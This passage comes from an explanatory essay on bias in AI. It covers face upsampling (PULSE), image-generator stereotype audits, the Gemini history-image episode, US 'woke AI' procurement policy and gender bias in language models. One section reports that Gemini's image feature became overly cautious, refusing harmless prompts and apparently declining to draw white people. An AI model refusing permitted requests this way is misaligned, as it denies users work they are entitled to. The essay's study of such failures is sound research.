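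Menon and colleagues looked for other causes too. They changed the region that PULSE searched and started the search from many random points, but neither seemed to make a difference. The artist Mario Klingemann, however, got more varied faces from the Obama picture using the same StyleGAN model and different starting points, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). He suspected the search method. Klingemann showed only a few pictures, and Menon and colleagues gave no figures for their test of starting points, so it's hard to say who was right about the Obama picture.

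### What LeCun and Gebru disagreed about

Machine learning "systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote on Twitter. He added that training the exact same system on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African.

Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She told him to watch a tutorial she had helped give. VentureBeat quotes her as saying in the tutorial that fairness is about society as well as data sets and math, and that engineers can't shy away from this.

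LeCun answered that he was not making that reduction and had meant only that the data caused the bias in this case. In a thread of 17 tweets, which The Gradient, an online AI magazine, collected with many of the replies, he listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning:

1. the data, including how people collect and format it
2. the features, meaning the properties of the input that the model uses
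3. the architecture of the model
4. the objective function, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize or maximize
5. how people deploy the system

LeCun ended by asking for a rational, unemotional discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent. Many readers thought he was lecturing a Black woman about her tone and her own field, while others thought his critics were misrepresenting him. Gebru declined to continue. He later wrote that he admired her work and hoped they could fight bias together.

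After the thread, LeCun and Gebru agreed that data could cause bias and was not the only cause, but they still differed over how much the other causes mattered. LeCun argued that data is the primary source of bias because modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels. He added that choosing one standard network over another won't make a system favor certain people. The engineering professor Maxim Raginsky called this a bold assertion that needed proof, because what a model learns depends on the data, architecture, objective and training procedure together.

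Part of this dispute was about words. LeCun preferred to fix the problem by showing the network each category equally often during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this was also an algorithmic choice. The fix can equally well be called an algorithmic choice or a change to the data.

The disagreement about responsibility was more serious. LeCun said bias had much worse consequences in a product than in an academic paper, so engineers had more reason than researchers to worry about it. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that research sets the norms for engineering. LeCun said he had never denied that. Gebru was also concerned about people using computer vision against marginalized groups, which better training photos would not prevent. A face recognition system that worked equally well on everyone could still help a government track a minority.

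### How an output rule favors the majority

Suppose a generator can draw 100 faces that fit a blurred photo, 70 of them white and 30 Black. A program that picks one of these at random will return a white face 70% of the time, while one that always picks from the most likely group will do so every time. The data are the same, but the split changes from 70/30 to 100/0, much as always choosing the most likely word made every surgeon "his".

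If 70% of the people in such photos are white, always guessing white gets their race right 70% of the time, while picking at random in the same proportions gets it right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But when the tool always guesses white, all its mistakes are on Black people, and a developer who checked only the overall accuracy would see an improvement.

PULSE doesn't follow either rule exactly, since it returns whichever matching face its search finds. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested it on cats and dogs, which are easier to tell apart than human races. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then ran PULSE on blurred pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats. With inputs of 8 by 8 pixels, it turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats, which raised the share of dogs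 from 80% of the inputs to about 95% of the outputs.

When they trained the generator on 80% cats instead, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only one of 500 cats into a dog. This supports LeCun's prediction about Senegal, because changing the data changed which group PULSE favored.

Jalal and colleagues also kept the dog-heavy generator and replaced the search. Their method, posterior sampling, picks a picture at random according to how likely each one is, given the blurred input. It turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, so dogs made up about 82% of the output. The new search removed most of the exaggeration without any change to the data.

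The cats still had a higher error rate. More than half of them came out as dogs, while only 12% of the dogs came out as cats, because the number of errors was similar for both groups but there were fewer cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that when there is a majority group and the blurred pictures are ambiguous, no method can both keep every group's share of the output correct and give every group the same error rate, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

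Maluleke and colleagues found a similar effect in face generators themselves. A later version of StyleGAN, trained on FFHQ, kept the share of Black faces at about 4%. But developers often use truncation, which pulls each random draw toward the average face and gives cleaner pictures. Strong truncation cut the share from about 4% to zero. People who compared the pictures preferred the truncated ones, which gives developers a reason to use strong truncation. With a mostly Black training set, truncation favored Black faces instead.

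The penalty a developer uses in training can change the output too. For example, ten faces might fit a blurred photo, seven with a skin brightness of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and three with a brightness of 30. The program has to produce one brightness value. The mean is 65 and the median is 80.

| Program's answer | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 65 (the mean) | 5,250 | 210 |
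| 80 (the median) | 7,500 | 150 |

A program that minimizes squared error will output 65, a blend that matches none of the ten faces. One that minimizes absolute error will output 80, no matter how dark the three darker faces are. In a reply to LeCun, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested the opposite, that squared error would make almost everyone look white and absolute error might let more people look Black. The example goes against his prediction but supports his main point that bias also comes from algorithmic choices.

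### Hooker's argument

*Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021), by the Google researcher Sara Hooker, criticizes the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own. Hooker points out that developers can rarely rely on fixing the data, because they would have to know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble and have complete labels for those characteristics and for anything that can stand in for them. Even correct data can cause problems. Stinson notes that fixing the data in the Toronto schools case would have meant giving pupils new surnames.

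Most of Hooker's examples involve rare cases. Training usually minimizes the average error, so a model can score well while failing on people who seldom appear in the data. In her lecture slides, *ML beyond accuracy*, she mentions a photo collection with very few blond men. A model trained on it may learn to treat blond hair as a sign that someone is a woman.

Compression can make such errors more common. To fit a model onto a phone, developers often delete most of its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) found that this hardly changes overall accuracy but causes many more errors on underrepresented features. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that deleting 95% of the weights in a model that identifies blond people raised its false positive rate by about 50% for men and 6% for everyone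 else.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) later qualified this finding, reporting that developers can remove up to 90% of a model's weights without adding bias if they choose the weights carefully and train the model further afterwards. Whether compression adds bias therefore depends on how the developer does it, which is the kind of design choice Hooker wanted people to examine.

Privacy techniques can also hurt small groups. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example, usually by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. This has little effect on accuracy when the training set has thousands of similar examples. Google PAIR, a group at Google that publishes interactive explanations of AI, illustrates the problem with handwritten digits. Left-slanting 1s are no harder to read than other 1s, but the training set has few of them,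 so a privacy-protected model learns them poorly. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that a gender classifier trained this way was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones. Privacy is a good reason to use the technique, but developers should know which groups lose accuracy as a result.

Hooker's last example is the length of training, and newer work supports her here. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model trained on very unbalanced data tends to learn the majority's patterns first. After that, the remaining errors on the minority add so little to the average error that training corrects them slowly. In one experiment, where about 3% of the images belonged to the minority, the researchers trained a model on the majority alone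 and then switched to all the data. The model needed another 469 passes through the data, on average, to settle on a solution that took the minority into account, although its weights changed by only about 0.6%. They say that developers typically train for a few hundred passes, so many could stop too soon. But ordinary training includes the minority from the start, so it may not take as long.

In all of these cases, the problem starts with a group that is rare in the data, so LeCun could still call data the primary source of the bias. But developers also chose how far to compress the model, how much noise to add and when to stop training, and those choices affected how much the minority suffered.

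### Choosing the data

After the Obama picture spread, Menon and colleagues wrote that PULSE had "likely inherited" its bias from StyleGAN's training data, though there could be other factors. They added a section on bias to their paper and a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose and limits. In the card, they described the face version as purely an art project and warned that it can't identify anyone, because the people in its pictures are imaginary. They acknowledged that almost 90% of the celebrity photos they had tested PULSE on were of white people. This was the accepted test set in their field, and they noted that bias may go unnoticed as a result.

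They then tested it on FairFace, a more racially balanced collection, using 100 photos from each group. PULSE found a matching face for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 90% of Latino people. If it returned a white face that matched a Black person's blurred photo, the researchers counted that as a success. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article on the controversy, wrongly reported that they had retrained PULSE on more diverse data and that these were its scores for getting race right. The results show that failed searches were probably not the main problem, but they don't show how often PULSE changed someone's race.

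Menon and colleagues chose StyleGAN for its image quality, though they did not collect FFHQ themselves. Some commenters quoted in The Gradient defended such choices, arguing that good datasets are expensive and that researchers need standard ones to compare their results. Developers of medical AI gave a similar defense in interviews for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*. "We're using the data we can get," one said.

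That constrains training, but it is a much weaker excuse for not testing. At five seconds a picture, PULSE could have processed 100 photos of Black people in under ten minutes. Raji called the failure to test for this negligent, which seems right by Stinson's definition. The case was fairly minor, since PULSE was a research demonstration and its makers disclosed the problem once others had found it.

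Developers who can't get better data can draw outputs at random instead of favoring the majority, as Jalal and colleagues did, or adjust a finished generator, as *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) proposes. They can also pick a different task. The media scholar Fabian Offert asked why the Duke team had used faces at all, when the university's press release said the technique could also sharpen satellite and microscope images.

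LeCun's explanation also makes the excuse harder to accept. If a model's output depends mainly on its training data, whoever chooses the data largely decides the output. Anyone who looked through FFHQ could have seen that most of the faces were white.

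## Generated pictures of people, from stereotypes to altered history

PULSE's mistake was easy to spot because Barack Obama's face is well known. A text-to-image generator works from a written prompt, which often describes no particular person. Someone who types "a photo of a software developer" gets a person with a sex, an age and a skin color, although the user specified none of them. No single picture of this kind can be wrong, so researchers generate many from the same prompt and count how often each group appears. Whether the counts look biased depends heavily on what the researchers compare them with.

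### Stable Diffusion and the American workforce

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, the model behind Lensa, with US employment statistics. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation.

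To sort the pictures, they used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. They ran CLIP on photos of people who had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the lists for each group. They then assigned each generated face to the group whose average list was closest to its own.

By this method, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of US software developers. All of the generated flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers were women, though Bianchi and colleagues describe women as only a slight majority of real flight attendants.

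In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white. Stable Diffusion reversed this difference rather than exaggerating it, depicting most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues think the model had learned to associate whiteness with prestige.

CLIP, which classified the faces, is part of Stable Diffusion, so it may share that model's biases. It also had to label every face white, Black or Asian, which left no proper category for many Latino workers. But classification errors would have to be enormous to explain a gap between 56% and 99%.

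Users also had trouble correcting the pictures. When the researchers asked for an African man and his mansion, Stable Diffusion generated a hut or a run-down building. A Google image search with similar words found a photo of a man in opulent African dress in front of an ornate house. So at least one such picture was on the web, but the model still didn't produce anything like it.

### Comparing the pictures with the training data

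A defender of Stable Diffusion could reply that it never learned from employment statistics. It learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so a fair test of the mirror would compare its output with those images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for gender in 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts. For comparison, they took a random 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They then calculated

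amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

A positive score means the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. For engineers, women appeared in 10% of the generated pictures and 25% of the training pictures. Those shares are 40 and 25 percentage points from an even split, so the score is 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong evidence of amplification.

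Then they looked at the captions. Captions in collections as large as LAION usually come from alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to their images, as Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Situating the social issues of image generation models*. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, but the researchers' prompts never did. People are also more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

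This changes the result for engineers. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The 25% figure combines the two groups. A prompt like "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender either, and the model's 10% matches the share in the second group.

Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. Training captions containing "president" included the presidents of a local business association and a cricket board, but when prompted with the word, the model generated pictures of a head of state, often an American one. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also tried selecting the captions whose wording was closest to each prompt.

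| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions that didn't mention gender.

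About two-thirds of the apparent amplification thus disappeared when they compared like with like. The remainder varied with the prompt: it was about one point for "A photo of the face of" and almost nine for "A portrait photo of". They could not fully explain it. Some of it may come from CLIP, whose training data are not public, or from settings that exaggerate a majority, as truncation did in StyleGAN. They tested only gender, so we can't tell from their study whether the nearly all-white software developers matched the training pictures.

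Bianchi and colleagues tested whether the pictures matched the American workforce, while Seshadri and colleagues tested whether they matched the training data, so their findings do not contradict each other. The Seshadri study is among the better pieces of evidence for the mirror defense, since it suggests that much of the gender skew was already present in captioned web pictures.

But the model was partly copying a habit of caption writers. If people write "female mechanic" for women and plain "mechanic" for men, a model that learns from them will treat the plain word as meaning a man, even when someone typing it into an image generator has simply left gender unspecified. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that developers rewrite training captions to resemble the prompts people really use. If that works, the skew depends on how developers prepare the data as well as on the web.

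### Five yardsticks for an engineer

The same set of pictures can pass or fail depending on what they are compared with. Stable Diffusion, for example, drew women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. The workforce figure below comes from 2023 US labor statistics, which *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used.

| Yardstick | Women | Verdict on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, any caption naming the job | 25% | Far too few women |
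| Training pictures, captions without gender | 10% | Exact match |
| American engineers | 16% | Somewhat too few |
| World population | About 50% | Far too few |
| Even split | 50% | Far too few |

If a developer raised the share of women to 16%, the pictures would match the American workforce. Critics could then complain that the model no longer followed its data, and also that it still drew five men for every woman.

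Matching the world population and splitting evenly give the same result for gender, but not for race. An even split among the three groups that Bianchi and colleagues used would make a third of the pictured software developers white. Matching the American workforce would make 56% of them white, and matching the world population would make much less than a third white, since most people live in Asia. A German user might reasonably ask why her pictures should match American employment.

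Even the choice of "the workforce" is debatable, because someone has to match the word in the prompt to an official category. Gupta and Brown compared "scientist" with a category in which 48% of workers are women. That category includes physicists, of whom about 20% are women, and psychologists, of whom about 75% are. For "cleaner" they averaged janitors (29% women) with maids and housekeepers (89%) and got 46%, a number they warn readers to treat with caution.

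Some results are indefensible despite these problems. The Stable Diffusion models that Gupta and Brown tested depicted 8–20% of cleaners as women, which is too low even for janitors.

### Newer image generators

Gupta and Brown tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion were fairer than earlier ones. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of the model and used software to classify the people's gender. Men appeared in 77% of the pictures from versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81% from XL and 70% from 3 Medium. In every version, the share of women was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce.

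Their figures for jobs that women mostly do are hard to explain as exaggerated stereotypes. In the US, 74% of the teachers in their chosen category are women, but only 17% of the teachers in version 2.1's pictures were. The results for social workers were about as bad. A model that exaggerated the usual image of a teacher would have drawn too many women. These versions seem to have drawn men by default, even for jobs where both the statistics and the stereotype point to women. Version 3 Medium did better on such jobs, with 45% men against 66% for XL.

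The choice of standard also affects their account of progress. They call the results for pilots a notable step backward because 3 Medium made 98% of them men, compared with 80–88% in earlier versions, which is further from an even split. But only 9% of American pilots are women, so compared with the workforce, the earlier versions drew too many women and 3 Medium draws too few.

All four versions are now old, and Gupta and Brown ran them at 512 by 512 pixels, a lower resolution than XL was designed for. They also made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which drew men about 69% of the time, compared with 85% for the Stable Diffusion models. That comparison favors OpenAI's model because the researchers tested it only on the five occupations where Stable Diffusion had been most stereotyped, and almost any other model would look better on a list chosen that way.

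*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) covers two newer commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as of January 2026. The prompts mentioned no occupation. They asked for "a person", "someone", "an individual" or "a human being", and each model answered each prompt 400 times. In both models' pictures, more than 96% of the people were white. The pictures therefore don't mirror the population of the world, where white people are a minority, or that of the US, where their share is well below 96%.

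The two models differed on gender, however, with Google's drawing mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit that used English and German prompts, found a similar spread among slightly older models. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew about as many women as men, FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men for one set of prompts, and Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew far more men than women.

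This spread is hard to explain with the mirror defense. If these models only reflected the same world, or the same web, they should err in the same direction. Either the companies trained them on different data or adjusted them differently afterwards, and in both cases the companies' choices helped decide who appeared in the pictures.

Audits go out of date quickly. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), a study of attractiveness, includes GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, which are newer than any model in the three studies of defaults. In those three studies, newer models have not become steadily more balanced. Some companies have roughly balanced the numbers of men and women, but the default person was still overwhelmingly white in early 2026.

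### Gemini's historical figures

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could draw people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the feature apparently refused to draw white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, called Google "woke". Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that Google had paused the feature by February 22, about three weeks after the launch.

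The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The feature relied on a separate image model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems that earlier image generators had run into, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures, and to show a range of people. Raghavan wrote that Google has users all over the world, and that they probably don't want everyone in pictures of football players or of someone walking a dog to have the same ethnicity.

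He said two things had then gone wrong. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which produced the altered history. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them. Google had not meant Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

Raghavan didn't describe the tuning in detail, but rewriting prompts could produce such a mistake. A developer can vary the people in generated pictures by having a program rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. If the program adds "of various ethnicities" whenever a prompt mentions people, it will add the phrase to prompts about Nazi soldiers as well as football players. To avoid this, the developer has to write a rule about when to leave a prompt alone, or train a model to recognize such cases.

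Google's changes were too broad, but OpenAI had run into the opposite problem in 2022. Its changes to its DALL-E generator seem to have been too narrow, covering occupations but missing less familiar stereotypes. OpenAI had filtered and balanced the training data, and Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E did show people of various skin tones and genders in different occupations. But when they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it drew a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else. When they changed "disabled" to "blonde", it showed her leading the meeting.

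Raghavan mostly didn't use the mirror defense. He could hardly have done so, because something Google had added made the pictures depart from the historical record. Toward the end of his post, however, he reminded readers that all language models hallucinate and that Gemini would make mistakes. That is a poor excuse here, because hallucinations are false statements or details that nobody intended a model to produce, while by Raghavan's own account Google intended the variety and failed to limit it.

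Gemini's critics had a reasonable point, since a model that Google had left closer to its training data would probably have drawn more accurate Vikings. But judging by Stable Diffusion, it would also have drawn software developers who were nearly all white. The episode supports leaving the model alone when users ask for historical figures, but it is little evidence for doing so when they ask for people in a given occupation.

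### A soldier in 1943 and a doctor

A user who requests "a German soldier in 1943" will normally expect the picture to show what real German soldiers looked like then, as photographs from the time do. A developer who knowingly makes it inaccurate misleads the user, even with good intentions. Here the developer has a duty to be faithful to the history itself, and matching the training pictures is useful only if they are historically accurate.

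Pictures of soldiers can vary and still be faithful to history. The German army included a legion of a few thousand Indians, most of them former prisoners of war, and a user who asks for one of them should get an Indian soldier. But the army had millions of soldiers, so a generator that showed them in their true proportions would almost never show an Indian to a user who didn't mention the legion.

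The prompt "a doctor" is different because it leaves the doctor's sex and race open. A sentence about a doctor can leave them open too, but a photorealistic picture of a face usually can't. Any default is therefore a decision about whom to show, and no fact about one particular doctor can settle it. Raghavan made much the same distinction when he contrasted generic requests with those for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical setting.

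A company that knows its image generator skews the race or gender of people in certain jobs, and leaves the skew in place, has chosen to keep it, even if it never recorded that choice. A developer might object that nobody at the company decided what doctors look like, and that no company can have a policy on every detail that prompts leave out, such as glasses, haircuts and wallpaper. That objection is fair for details like wallpaper but much weaker for the race and gender of people at work, because researchers were publishing on this problem in image search results by 2015.

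A developer who treats the default as a decision still has to choose what it should be. A company could match the workforce in the user's country, which suits a picture meant to look typical, or aim for an even split, which suits a set of illustrations meant for everybody. It could also vary the people across the several pictures it returns, or ask the user. Reasonable people will disagree about these options, but it is harder to justify making at most 18% of scientists women, as the Stable Diffusion models did, when almost half of American scientists, broadly defined, are women.

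Some requests fall in between. "A surgeon in 1950s London" describes no particular person, but the setting limits what a typical surgeon looked like. A user who requests "a pope" needs an accurate picture for a history lesson but an invented one for a novel set in 2150. The purpose may not be clear from the prompt, in which case a sensible default is to follow the historical record and let the user ask for something different.

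### The "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said that day, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order's first example is an unnamed "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, plainly a reference to Gemini.

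The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

1. Truth-seeking. A model must answer truthfully when a user wants factual information or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality. A model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

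A company can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as its system prompt. If an agency cancels a contract because the company won't comply, the company pays for removing the model. The order covers only federal purchases, and Trump said in it that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers buy.

The first principle is a sensible standard for historical pictures, and it matches what Raghavan said Gemini should have done. But it applies to requests for facts. An open request such as "a doctor" doesn't ask for facts, so it comes under the second principle. Under that principle, the order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, and the ban applies to what developers do intentionally.

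Suppose two companies have models that describe or draw scientists, and both models start out making 10% of them women. One company leaves its model alone. The other adjusts it to 48%, the share among American scientists. The second model is now more accurate, but only the second company has intentionally changed how often women appear. It could cite the statistics in its defense, and a contracting officer might well agree, but the first company would have nothing to explain. By focusing on intention, the order treats whatever comes out of the training data as neutral, as the mirror defense does.

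The order's leading example is about pictures, but the order defines a language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so an image generator doesn't count as one. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies to apply the rules to image tools "where practicable".

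The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, instructions for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. For more sensitive uses, they can also ask for system prompts, the results of the seller's own bias tests and details of its content filters. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

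Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes OMB for letting companies evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. The text of the guidance supports this criticism. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, and the minimum list includes no independent test. An agency could therefore comply without anyone outside the company checking what the model produces.

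The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had their own objections to parts of the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

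The GSA largely conceded on the wording. Its final clause mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). A company must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially increase bias. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), and formal rulemaking is still to come.

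The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. In an October 20 memo, its head of contracting policy said that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and supplied template language for writing the principles into contracts, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

The GSA's clause partly addresses Hickok's concern, because it reserves the government's right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Established tests exist for political slant, though they are disputed. But to test how a model describes or draws people, the government would first have to choose a standard, which the clause leaves to "other factors determined by the Government".

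## Language models that judge people by gender, race and dialect

Unlike a picture generator, a language model can describe a doctor without specifying the doctor's sex, and it can assess a job applicant without considering her name. When a model brings in sex or race anyway, its defenders usually say it learned the association from human writing. That is often true, and researchers had good evidence for it years before ChatGPT.

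### Word associations and real jobs

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* in *Science*. They studied word embeddings, an older technique in which a program uses a large body of text to give each word a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers used GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, built from 840 billion words of web text.

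Their 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, explains how they measured whether an occupation leaned male or female:

1. Take a word such as "nurse" and calculate how similar its list is to the lists for eight female words ("woman", "she", "daughter" and so on). Average the results.
2. Do the same with eight male words.
3. Subtract the male average from the female one.
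4. Divide by the standard deviation of all 16 similarities, so that different occupations are on the same scale.

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.50 to the female words and 0.40 to the male ones, and the standard deviation was 0.06, the word would score about 1.7. A word closer to the male words gets a negative score.

They compared the scores of 50 occupations with the share of women in each, according to US labor statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is among the strongest evidence for the mirror defense, because GloVe is built from counts of which words appear near one another and still gave a good estimate of the share of American plumbers or librarians who were women.

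But a correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If GloVe had doubled every gap between male and female occupations, the correlation would still be 0.90, so this test can't detect amplification. According to the draft, methods like GloVe substantially strengthen the signal found in plain word counts.

The same measure also detected prejudice. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words such as "love" and "peace", and white Americans' names were closer to those words than Black Americans' names were. The difference between the two sets of names was 1.41 on a scale with a maximum of 2. A separate test used names from an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name and found that applicants with white names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The difference between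 those names was 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another.

No labor statistic could make the result about pleasantness accurate. A program that learns from text absorbs a fact about plumbers and a prejudice about names in the same way, and the numbers it learns don't distinguish them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of software that judges film reviews by adding up how pleasant the words are. Such software would rate a sentence more favorably if the name in it were typically white. They conclude that developers can't remove such prejudice entirely and must compensate for it, and that explaining where a prejudice came from doesn't justify acting on it.

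### The doctor, the nurse and "she"

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested whether associations like those in embeddings affect chatbots' answers. They asked four models released that year about sentences like "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could grammatically refer to either person.

They wrote 15 sentences, each pairing a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one. Each sentence had four versions, with the jobs in either order and with either "he" or "she", and they gave every version to each model three times. The versions help distinguish possible reasons for an answer. If a model always chose the subject of the sentence, or always chose the nurse because nurses more often have to account for being late, its answer would not depend on the pronoun. A model that links jobs to sexes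 will switch from the nurse to the doctor when "she" becomes "he".

The models' answers changed with the pronoun. With "she" in the sentence, they were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job, and with "he" they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. They pointed out the sentence's ambiguity only 5% of the time. When the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", all four models identified the right person at least 97% of the time, even when the doctor was a woman. So the models could set the stereotype aside when the sentence was unambiguous.

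Turning a likely guess into a constant answer exaggerates the pattern behind it, as it did for the surgeon who was always "his". A defender could say that guessing the nurse is sensible, but that guess would often be wrong. Suppose 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and that each is equally likely to be late. The odds that "she" is the nurse are then 90 to 40, a probability of about 69%. A careful reader would lean toward the nurse but expect to be wrong almost a third of the time. The models usually just named one person, and 90% of the time they gave the same answer on all three tries.

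Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed and with official employment figures for those jobs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Pronoun | Agreement with people's beliefs | Agreement with job statistics |
|---|---|---|
| "He" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
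| "She" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The models therefore followed beliefs more closely than facts, although the difference for "she" was tiny. The researchers had also used the ratings to pick the jobs, which may have improved the fit. More notably, the models connected women with stereotypically male jobs less often than either the beliefs or the statistics would predict. There was no matching effect for men.

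The models' explanations did not help identify the reason. In a sentence about a professor and a teaching assistant, one model matched "he" to the professor, with the explanation that "professor" was the closest noun. When the pronoun was "she", the model chose the teaching assistant, with the same explanation.

Kotek and colleagues, two of whom worked at Apple, state the mirror defense as a question: "The models are simply reflecting society, why is that bad?" They answer that few women hold certain jobs because barriers kept them out, so even an accurate reflection of today's figures helps perpetuate the effects of those barriers. Adults who encounter a stereotype may come to believe it, and children may drop interests that seem not meant for them. They add that a company could defend leaving its model alone only if the product's purpose were to reflect and amplify biased beliefs, which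 it almost never is.

This is a reasonable answer, but the research they cite is about stereotypes in general, not chatbots. The answer is also weaker against some uses than others. A student who asks what share of surgeons are women, for example, needs the true figure, even if past injustice helped produce it.

Companies have long since replaced those four models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) counted the pronouns that 22 later or similar models used for people in various jobs. For jobs stereotyped as female, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "she" more than 45% of the time and "he" less than 4%. In an Italian test, *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini choose between two jobs for a person. Gemini never chose "manager" over "assistant" when the pronoun was "she". Some Italian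 managers are women, so the answers didn't match the workforce or any sensible estimate of it.

Both tests appeared in mid-2025 and many of the models tested were already old, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026. They do show that the problem persisted in models released after 2023.

### Prejudice against a dialect

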